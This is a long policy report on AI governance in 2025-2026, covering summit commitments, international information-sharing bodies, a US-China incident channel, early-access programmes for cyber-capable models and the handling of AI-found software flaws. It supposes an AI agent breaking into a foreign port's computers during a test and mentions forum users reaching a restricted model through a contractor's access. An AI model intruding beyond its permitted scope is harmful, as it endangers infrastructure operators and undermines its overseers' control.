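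It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first model card, a summary of its properties and tests, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, but TIME reported that the company had given the UK institute access only after release. The delay in publishing test results is a stronger complaint than the late access. The commitments ask a company to explain "how, if at all" it involves outsiders such as governments, so giving them late access, or none, doesn't clearly break the commitments.

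Outsiders have almost no evidence of whether companies would keep their most important promise, to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 is probably the closest public example, but the company made that decision itself and still gave selected organisations access. Outsiders also cannot check what companies have told their home governments in confidence.

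### What information the lasting bodies carry

Several bodies continue to work between summits. Some came from the G7 or the United Nations and not from the summits themselves.

| Body | What information moves | Between whom | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Evidence on capabilities, risks and safeguards | From researchers to governments and the public | A broad survey of mostly published work |
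| Network of institutes | Testing methods and results of joint exercises | Between members, with public summaries | High on methods, low on dangerous capabilities |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies' answers to a questionnaire | From companies to the public, through the OECD | Company-wide practices, few facts about individual models |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | Summaries of research, and national positions | From experts to all UN members, and between governments | Very general |
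| US-China incident channel | Alerts about serious incidents | Between two governments | Not published |

Bengio's team published an interim report for the Seoul summit, the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The UK institute provides the secretariat. The experts assess evidence and do not recommend policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to take part. Even so, the United States declined to back the second edition, according to TIME.

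The report is probably most useful to governments without their own testers, because it gives them an account of the science that doesn't come from a company. But its experts mostly work from published evidence, so it can't fill in what companies keep secret. It also goes out of date quickly. The team added two shorter updates in autumn 2025 to keep up, and the 2026 edition appeared months before that summer's break-ins, so it doesn't cover them.

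#### The network of institutes

The safety institutes' network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States as members. In December 2025 its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and chose the UK as coordinator. The new name leaves out "safety", as do the current names of the British and American institutes. It also better describes the members' joint work, which is mostly comparing ways of testing.

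They have run at least three joint exercises. In the first, teams tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages. Small differences in how each team set up the same test could change the results, so two governments might reach different conclusions about a model only because their methods differed.

The second exercise tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and automated grades did not always match human ones. The third exercise tested agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and another on cybersecurity. The participants used public benchmarks and said they cared more about the problems of running such tests than about the scores.

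These exercises improve each institute's own tests. Members learn much less about the newest models, since the first two exercises used models that anyone could download and no developer had to share confidential information.

#### The G7 code and the United Nations

The G7 countries agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, under the Hiroshima AI Process. One of its 11 actions is to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a seven-section questionnaire on how companies apply the code. About 20 organisations answered in the first round, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several large Japanese companies.

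The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them. Readers can learn that a company has a procedure for handling incidents, but usually not how many incidents it has had or whether the procedure worked. Companies answer the same questions, which makes them easier to compare. The answers are most useful in countries such as Japan, where the law requires little disclosure.

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve as individuals and write a yearly summary of research on the non-military uses of AI. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé. A second meeting is due in New York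 in 2027.

The UN includes many countries outside the institutes' network. Those countries also have an interest in incidents, because an AI agent can break into a server anywhere. But a body in which every government takes part is a poor place to share sensitive test results, and neither UN body can require companies to provide them.

### Do summits produce only declarations?

Critics of the summits have a good deal of evidence. None of the four summit declarations is binding, and the most widely supported of the recent ones has the weakest terms. The agenda has also moved away from safety. CSIS notes that the organisers dropped "safety" from the summit's title in Paris and again in New Delhi, as international meetings turned towards investment, adoption and national control over technology. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) similarly describes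 the week as strong on investment and weak on binding commitments.

The argument for the summits is that they created the institutes and a shared body of evidence, which is partly right. The case is strongest for South Korea, whose president promised an institute at the Seoul summit and opened it six months later, and for the network, which came directly from what leaders agreed there. It is weaker for Britain and the United States. The British government had set up its institute's forerunner months before the Bletchley summit, so something like the institute would probably have existed anyway, and the Biden administration signed its executive order on AI two days before that summit opened. In both cases the summit gave the government a date and an audience for its plans more than a reason to make them.

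The safety frameworks are the best evidence that a summit changed what companies did. Several companies published theirs in the last days before the Paris deadline, so the deadline probably had an effect. The EU's Code of Practice and the laws in California, New York and Illinois then built on the same idea, turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty for many of the same companies. Legislators might have thought of this without the Seoul summit, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, but they would have had fewer examples to work from.

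Defenders of the summits have the stronger case on Bletchley and Seoul, and critics have it on Paris and New Delhi. The first two summits assigned specific tasks with deadlines, such as writing a report or publishing a framework. Geneva might do the same by assigning someone to draft a common form for reporting incidents, which governments could adopt without agreeing on how to regulate AI.

### How national security limits sharing

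The most useful test results are often the most dangerous to share. If an institute finds that a model can break into a certain kind of industrial controller, others can't check the finding without a description of how the model did it, which would also help an attacker. Governments therefore tend to share such results with one or two close allies. The British and American institutes signed an agreement to work together in April 2024 and tested some models jointly that year, but the other members of the network did not necessarily see everything the two institutes found.

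American policy became more restrictive in 2026. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked people who were not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. That autumn the White House interrupted even Britain's early access to new models, so countries such as Kenya and Brazil can't expect detailed results from American tests. CAISI's newer agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which will probably make sharing harder because the results may be classified.

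Qiao and colleagues found that sharing risk information across borders and practising for incidents together were among the clearest gaps in the 24 countries they assessed. Governments could close part of the information gap without sharing dangerous details. An institute could tell its counterparts that a model had passed a certain level of hacking ability, which kinds of system were at risk and which fix to install, but leave out the method. The recipients would have to trust the sender, but they would have more warning than they get now.

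### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The channel between the United States and China is unusual because it would carry warnings between rivals. The White House announced it on 25 September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit, together with a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. The Chinese government published nearly identical wording the next day, but called it a dialogue on AI where the Americans had called it one on "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

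Neither government defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States had earlier proposed an alert system for incidents that count as national security threats. If that became the threshold, many events like those of summer 2026 would fall below it, and the channel would carry very few messages. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

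On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China would establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or how the recipient should respond. China's public summary did not mention pre-release testing.

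Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent's main news on AI afterwards was that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. The agreement concerns weapons and does not answer the questions about the channel. The two leaders are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

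Researchers had already suggested how such a channel could work. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* proposes a voluntary arrangement, limited to technical information, that the two sides would use regularly so that it would work in an emergency. Koh's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* draws on the agreement under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information but warns that distrust could slow it down.

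The main danger is that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's agent breaks into a Chinese port's computers during a test. Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American servers, and a quick message from Washington could stop them from treating it as a hostile act. But Washington can send that message only if it knows about the intrusion. The developer might take days to notice, as in the Hugging Face case, and would have no clear federal duty to report it. The port might have to tell Chinese authorities within an hour if it counted as critical infrastructure.

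The Chinese government could therefore learn of the break-in well before the US government knew that an American agent was responsible. Here the channel would be more useful for asking questions than for sending warnings, and the US government would need a way to get answers quickly from American companies.

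## Who gets early access to powerful models for defence?

AI companies mostly choose who gets early access to their most powerful models. They have favoured large technology firms, operators of critical infrastructure and the US government, while smaller organisations and foreign governments have usually had to wait. Since August 2026 the US government has had a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release and helping to choose who gets them first, but the White House decided not to publish it.

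### Why give defenders a head start?

Early access is meant to let the people who maintain software fix its flaws before attackers get a model that can find them. This only works if defenders actually get such a model before attackers do, they can act on what they find, and the model doesn't leak in the meantime.

Closed models are only four to seven months ahead of downloadable ones at hacking, depending on the test. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, a downloadable model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on narrow hacking tasks, but on long simulated attacks it only matched one from November 2025. Defenders may therefore have more time to prepare for elaborate attacks than for ones that exploit a single flaw.

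Defenders may not be able to keep up with the flaws they find. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by June the first organisations to use Anthropic's Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the bottleneck is now checking, disclosing and patching them.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that members of a private online forum got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its restricted release. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from leaked information about the company's past practices. The group reportedly did not use Mythos for cyberattacks. This was less serious than a theft of the model's weights, because Anthropic could still shut the users out. But the group needed only one contractor's access,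 and every organisation that joins an early-access programme adds more people who could misuse theirs.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing and said it would not offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to the model.

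Members could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic asked them to share lessons with each other where they could, and promised a public report within 90 days.

Anthropic paid for most of the early use. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million for each of the first 50 or so organisations if split equally. After that, members would pay $25 per million tokens (small units of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

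On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also got access.

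Even then, Glasswing had only about 200 members. Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. In October it opened a larger scheme with three levels of access and began moving Glasswing's members to the highest level.

### OpenAI's trusted-access programme

OpenAI favoured wider access from the start. *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), which it published in late April, criticised limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners", without naming Anthropic. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, users who passed stricter checks got models that refused fewer security requests.

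In May, OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). SecurityBrief UK reports that individuals who wanted the most permissive models had to turn on extra account security. The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access.

The two companies' current terms are fairly similar. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and the Daybreak help page from OpenAI.

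| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity check and basic account security; decision usually within two days |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Authorised simulated attacks, writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of expertise, background checks, tighter security; decision in two weeks or more |
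| Anthropic: Specialized | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government; no target date |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Confirming flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents | Organisations and adults | Review of identity, purpose and risk |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Advanced security assessments, controlled research on flaws | Organisations | Separate approval, with a further one for the GPT-6 Cyber model |

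Users need a suitable account with either company, and OpenAI warns that buying one doesn't guarantee approval. The companies also have a commercial interest in this work. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue.

Both programmes limit users to systems they own or have permission to test. Anthropic also lets approved security firms use its models on behalf of customers, after a separate application. This could be important for small hospitals and water utilities, which may have no staff who could use the models directly.

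### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a federal process for early access, separate from CAISI's testing agreements. Section 3 of the order works as follows:

1. **Classified benchmarks.** The agencies develop secret tests of a model's advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold. They can share results with developers "as appropriate".
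2. **Designation.** The director of the NSA decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask for this decision while it is still building the model.
3. **Government access.** The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The framework must include protections for confidentiality and intellectual property.
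4. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government work together to choose the organisations that get the model next, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.
5. **No compulsory licence.** Nothing in section 3 authorises the government to make developers get permission before they build or release a model.

Under the order, the 30 days in the third step come before release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often describe this step as 30 days before public release.

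Government-only access also shortens the defenders' lead, because rival developers keep working during the review. If a downloadable model will catch up in four to seven months, a month of government-only access takes up between a seventh and a quarter of that lead. An earlier draft asked for models up to 90 days before launch, according to BOL News' *OpenAI to submit future ChatGPT models for US government review*. The full 90 days would have taken up most of a four-month lead.

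The last step prevents officials from treating section 3 as a licensing power, but it doesn't remove powers they have under other laws or stop them from asking a company to wait.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. Officials went through the document with companies the next day.

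Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration review the models, which they want to be nearly ready for release. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it.

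The framework would also limit employees' access to the model during those 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would restrict internal use of a powerful model for a few weeks, which no US state law does.

The framework excludes open models and says that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This makes practical sense because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, but that is also a good reason to review one before release. Attackers get an open model as soon as it is published, so defenders have a head start only if someone gives them the model earlier. The exclusion also covers Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, though they probably would not have submitted their models to the NSA anyway.

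In mid-October, when the framework was still secret, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing them with other governments.

### How GPT-6 Astra reached its users

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was among the first major models released after the government completed the framework. All dates are in 2026.

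- **7 August:** OpenAI says it can't rule out that Astra has "critical" cyber abilities. It slows development and tells the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also promises to test the model with government agencies and selected AI safety organisations.
- **1 September:** OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model has reached the critical level. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. A small group gets full use of these abilities, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declines to name the organisations.
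- **By 3 September:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, confirms that the administration has reviewed Astra, and calls the review "productive" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).
- **3 September:** OpenAI releases Astra to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak programme. Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers will get it "in the coming days".

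The limited release came only 27 days after the first warning, and OpenAI has not said how long the government had the model during that time. The Daybreak organisations then got access only days before ordinary customers.

Their more lasting advantage was a less restricted version of Astra. Organisations with Daybreak Red approval get fewer refusals, while most other customers get the model with its normal safeguards. OpenAI conceded that these safeguards would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company without approval may therefore find that Astra refuses to help confirm a flaw in the company's own software.

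Even when the US government has access to a model, some parts of it may not. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that, on the day of Astra's release, the Pentagon reaffirmed its own ban on Anthropic's Mythos.

### The British government's trial

The best public evidence of what a government can do with these models comes from Britain. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a trial in which staff from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to look for flaws in the government's own public code. Specialists from the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre helped them.

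The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each code repository through six AI stages, each of which challenged the previous stage's findings, and then had a person check every line of the results. Another ran ordinary scanning software, then had a model investigate whether an attacker could combine the weaknesses the software found. A third wrote reusable instructions so that other staff could repeat its checks across hundreds of services.

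The teams produced 407 findings, some of them critical. One critical flaw let an outsider run code on a government system by posting a specially written comment on a public code page, and could have been used to steal passwords and other secrets. The government fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the flaws.

The models cost £13,000 to run, or about £32 per finding and £1,400 per organisation. These figures leave out staff time, which was probably the larger cost. The government didn't publish how many of the 407 findings were critical, and some were weaknesses that staff already knew about and had protected against. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell how much the same experts would have found using ordinary tools.

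The trial's lessons partly weaken the case for exclusive access. The organisers concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how people used it, and that many models just behind the frontier did about as well at scanning code. When the AI Security Institute tested its own cloud systems, the methods that took more human effort also gave more useful results. Defenders without the newest model can therefore still find many flaws, but so can attackers. A second phase of the trial will include more departments and private code.

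### Objections and replies

#### Secrecy

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit cited by Nolan, objects that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only tech companies know them. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency, whose decisions people can question, to oversee frontier AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly calls for evidence that others can verify.

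There is a good reason to keep the benchmarks secret. Publishing detailed tests could show an attacker which methods worry the government most, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the rest of the framework, which the order never required officials to classify. The White House could publish how it chooses trusted partners, how many models it has reviewed and how long each review took, without helping an attacker.

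#### Favour to large firms

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that early access could give trusted partners a competitive advantage. This is most plausible for security companies. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were launch partners in Glasswing, and they could use what they learned to improve products that compete with those of smaller firms. Developers of open models worry instead that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them.

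Supporters can reply that large firms maintain the software everyone else uses. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, a village school benefits without using the AI model. That justifies starting with these firms, but it is a weaker reason to keep others waiting once the most widely used software has been through a first round of checks.

#### Small operators

A shared fix doesn't help with a water utility's own badly configured network. To address such problems, the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to tools, including covered models where appropriate. OpenAI plans to reach such organisations through security firms and industry bodies. Anthropic set up a $35 million fund in August, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026), but it consists of usage credits and mainly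 supports open-source developers.

In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro propose $500 million in federal matching credits for finding and reducing flaws in critical or widely used systems. The British trial suggests that the models are fairly cheap and that skilled people are scarcer. The money would probably help small operators more if they could also spend it on staff to check the results and fix the flaws.

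#### Allies

Allied organisations such as NATO and ENISA have had some access, but allies can't rely on it. Fortune (2026) reports that the US export-control directive forced Anthropic to take its newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models offline ten days after the company expanded Glasswing. People briefed on the August framework could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

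The American government can reasonably choose to protect its own systems first. But hospitals and banks in allied countries run much of the same software, and an attacker who breaks into one of them may be able to reach American organisations connected to it. Giving allies access after a short delay is easier to justify than leaving them out.

#### Voluntary in name only

The release of GPT-5.6 in June is the main evidence for this objection. The White House asked OpenAI to offer the model only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners got access and that Altman told employees the government was approving it "customer by customer". Tom's Hardware cites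 sources who say that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval.

According to Cybersecurity Dive, OpenAI complied but said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders. The public launch came on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official denied this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that no such permission "is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models.

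The official is right about the order, and OpenAI called its own decision voluntary. But OpenAI agreed only two weeks after the export-control directive had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to think that refusing would hurt it. This happened before the framework existed, and Altman was much more positive about Astra's review in September. A better test would be a company declining a review and releasing its model anyway, but no developer of a leading closed model is publicly known to have tried this.

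## How are AI-found software flaws shared and fixed?

People who find a software flaw usually report it privately to whoever maintains the software, and the details become public only after a fix is out. AI has made finding and confirming flaws much faster, but people still have to approve and install the fixes, and they are far behind. A November 2026 review of Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws counted only about 4 per cent as fixed. Since July 2026 the US government has run a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to sort the growing number of reports, but it can't force anyone to fix the flaws.

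### From discovery to public disclosure

Security researchers call this practice coordinated vulnerability disclosure. It is a compromise between publishing immediately, which helps attackers, and promising to stay silent forever, which gives the maintainer little reason to hurry. Many finders therefore set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish whether or not a fix is ready.

Project Glasswing's early results suggest that AI's biggest effect has been on finding software flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025.

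Someone then has to check that a flaw is real and new. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how analysts do this for CISA. They check whether the flaw already has a case, or a number in the main public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). If not, they put the finder in touch with the software's vendor and ask the vendor to confirm the claim.

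Models can now do much of the work of checking whether reported flaws are real. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, says in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that worries about validation are "probably a bit outdated", because users of Mythos and similar models have become much better at weeding out false reports. This doesn't necessarily save maintainers work, because they have to fix real flaws rather than just dismiss false reports.

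Whoever finds a flaw can notify the software's maintainer directly or use the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a secure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* allows anonymous reports through VINCE. Reaching everyone affected is hard because many commercial products contain open-source code, which anyone can use and modify, but few companies document which open-source code their products contain. After hackers exploited the open-source logging tool Log4j in 2021, CISA and the companies involved needed months to find and fix the affected software, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

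A model can often draft a patch in minutes, but the maintainer still has to check that the patch removes the flaw without breaking anything else.

Once a fix is released, operators need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. With open-source software, anyone can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March the security firm Mandiant said that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. Operators may need much longer to install them, since a hospital or power plant can't restart its equipment whenever a vendor releases an update. Patching in a hurry also carries risks. The US director of national intelligence attributed an outage at the NSA in November to the rush to patch AI-found flaws, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling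 up, and AI is raising the stakes* (November 2026).

The last step is to publish the flaw, usually with a CVE number and a severity score. To cope with the volume of new flaws, CISA stopped issuing weekly roundups of them in September so that it could concentrate on helping companies decide which to fix first, according to *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026). It also published a plan to improve CVE records. *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* (Starks, 2026) reports that experts were sceptical of the plan, partly because CISA had not released the baseline figures that would show whether the records were improving.

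### What an early leak did to PHP

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In autumn 2026 security researchers audited it with OpenAI and Google models, found two critical flaws and reported them. News of the flaws became public early, and PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October, as The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026).

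Site owners had to choose between keeping their sites open with a known flaw and restricting access. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

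That is a fairly good outcome, though it is hard to know how much was due to the fast fixes and how much to attackers being less capable than people feared. A leak can be dangerous even if it doesn't include the attack itself. Once attackers know that a program has a serious flaw, they can use their own models to look for it, and the maintainers lose time they would have spent testing the fix and warning large users.

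### The repair backlog

Anthropic publishes a ledger of flaws that its models have found. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). About 4 per cent of these 5,083 flaws were therefore marked as fixed. Even if maintainers had made all 217 fixes in three months, they would need more than five years to fix the rest at the same pace.

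The actual situation may be better than this. A maintainer can fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger, and many of the reports may have been recent. The ledger probably also leaves out many flaws that companies found and fixed in their own products.

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws. That share has barely changed as the number of recorded flaws has surged, so the number exploited has risen from fewer than 700 in 2025 to roughly 1,400 in 2026.

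CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" in August, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. CISA has also encouraged civilian federal agencies to deal first with the flaws that attackers are most likely to exploit. This is sensible, but it relies on predicting well which flaws those are, and an attacker may be able to combine several minor flaws into a serious attack.

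### What does Gold Eagle do?

Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Section 2(d) sets its tasks:

- coordinate who scans which software, so that teams don't duplicate each other's work;
- find flaws and check that they are real;
- decide which repairs should come first, and help to distribute the fixes.

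The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline, and said it had already begun to take in and rank flaws. Officials told reporters that closed models such as Mythos would look for flaws and government and industry engineers would work on fixes together. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that officials were still building a way to distribute the information without leaks.

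In August, CISA described a narrower role for Gold Eagle. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026) says that it screens AI-generated reports in bulk and removes duplicates, and that reports meeting the standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. The publicly visible part of Gold Eagle is therefore mostly a filter for VINCE, which already existed. CISA wants people reporting ordinary flaws to keep using VINCE.

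A clearinghouse could still help, according to Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist and chief executive of Luta Security. She told Cybersecurity Dive that it could turn "AI noise into defensive signal" if it checked findings before they reached maintainers and sent fixes to everyone affected. But she doubts that the CERT Coordination Center, the Carnegie Mellon team that handles the reports, has enough analysts. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Lorenc expects most finders to keep reporting flaws to maintainers first.

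Gold Eagle also depends on companies to volunteer what they know. It coordinates repairs but does not order them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Shane Barney, a former federal security official, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix yet unless they know what legal protection they will get.

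It is difficult to judge what the programme has achieved. Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the launch announcement didn't name the companies taking part; Anthropic has said that it will. A CISA official discussed Gold Eagle's work in October at an event covered by Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026), but public accounts give no count of the flaws the programme has received, confirmed or helped to fix. Moussouris asked for a baseline in August, warning that without one nobody would ever know whether Gold Eagle had helped.

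### Why does the Treasury lead it?

The order doesn't explain this choice. The most likely reason is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos, and the Treasury already works closely with them. At the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke mainly about protecting the financial system. Consumer Finance Monitor's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026) takes his emphasis as a sign that the administration expects the financial sector to be among the main beneficiaries.

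Critics would have chosen CISA to lead instead of the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the AI coding security firm Corridor, says Congress gave CISA this role, and wants the administration to restaff the agency and rebuild its partnerships. Moussouris says researchers and vendors have built decades of trust with the CERT Coordination Center and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither. CISA seems to do much of the daily work anyway, so the Treasury's leadership may matter most when officials set priorities. Under the Treasury, for example, they could deal with a flaw in banking software before an equally dangerous one in water-treatment equipment.

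Whoever leads the clearinghouse, its central store of unfixed flaws is an obvious target. Moussouris asks why an attacker would break into more than a thousand software projects and companies when one database holds what they know. In November, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, took some systems offline after a cyber incident (Arghire, 2026, *US Treasury's FinCEN Disconnects Systems Following Cyber Incident*). The incident has no known link to Gold Eagle, whose reports go through Carnegie Mellon's platform. But a leak from the clearinghouse could expose far more flaws than the two involved in the PHP emergency.

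### Do other bodies already do this work?

| Body | What it mainly shares | Overlap with Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| VINCE and the CERT Coordination Center | Individual flaws, privately, between finders and vendors | High, though Gold Eagle feeds into it |
| Akrites, Athena and Lightwell | Flaws and fixes, mainly in open-source software | High |
| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Warnings and defence plans, between CISA and companies | Some, when a fix is urgent |
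| Sector information-sharing centres | Threat warnings within one industry, such as banking or water | Some; they could pass on Gold Eagle's advice |
| Proposed AI information-sharing centre | AI-related security threats, across industries | Depends on its final design |
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, between AI developers | Low |

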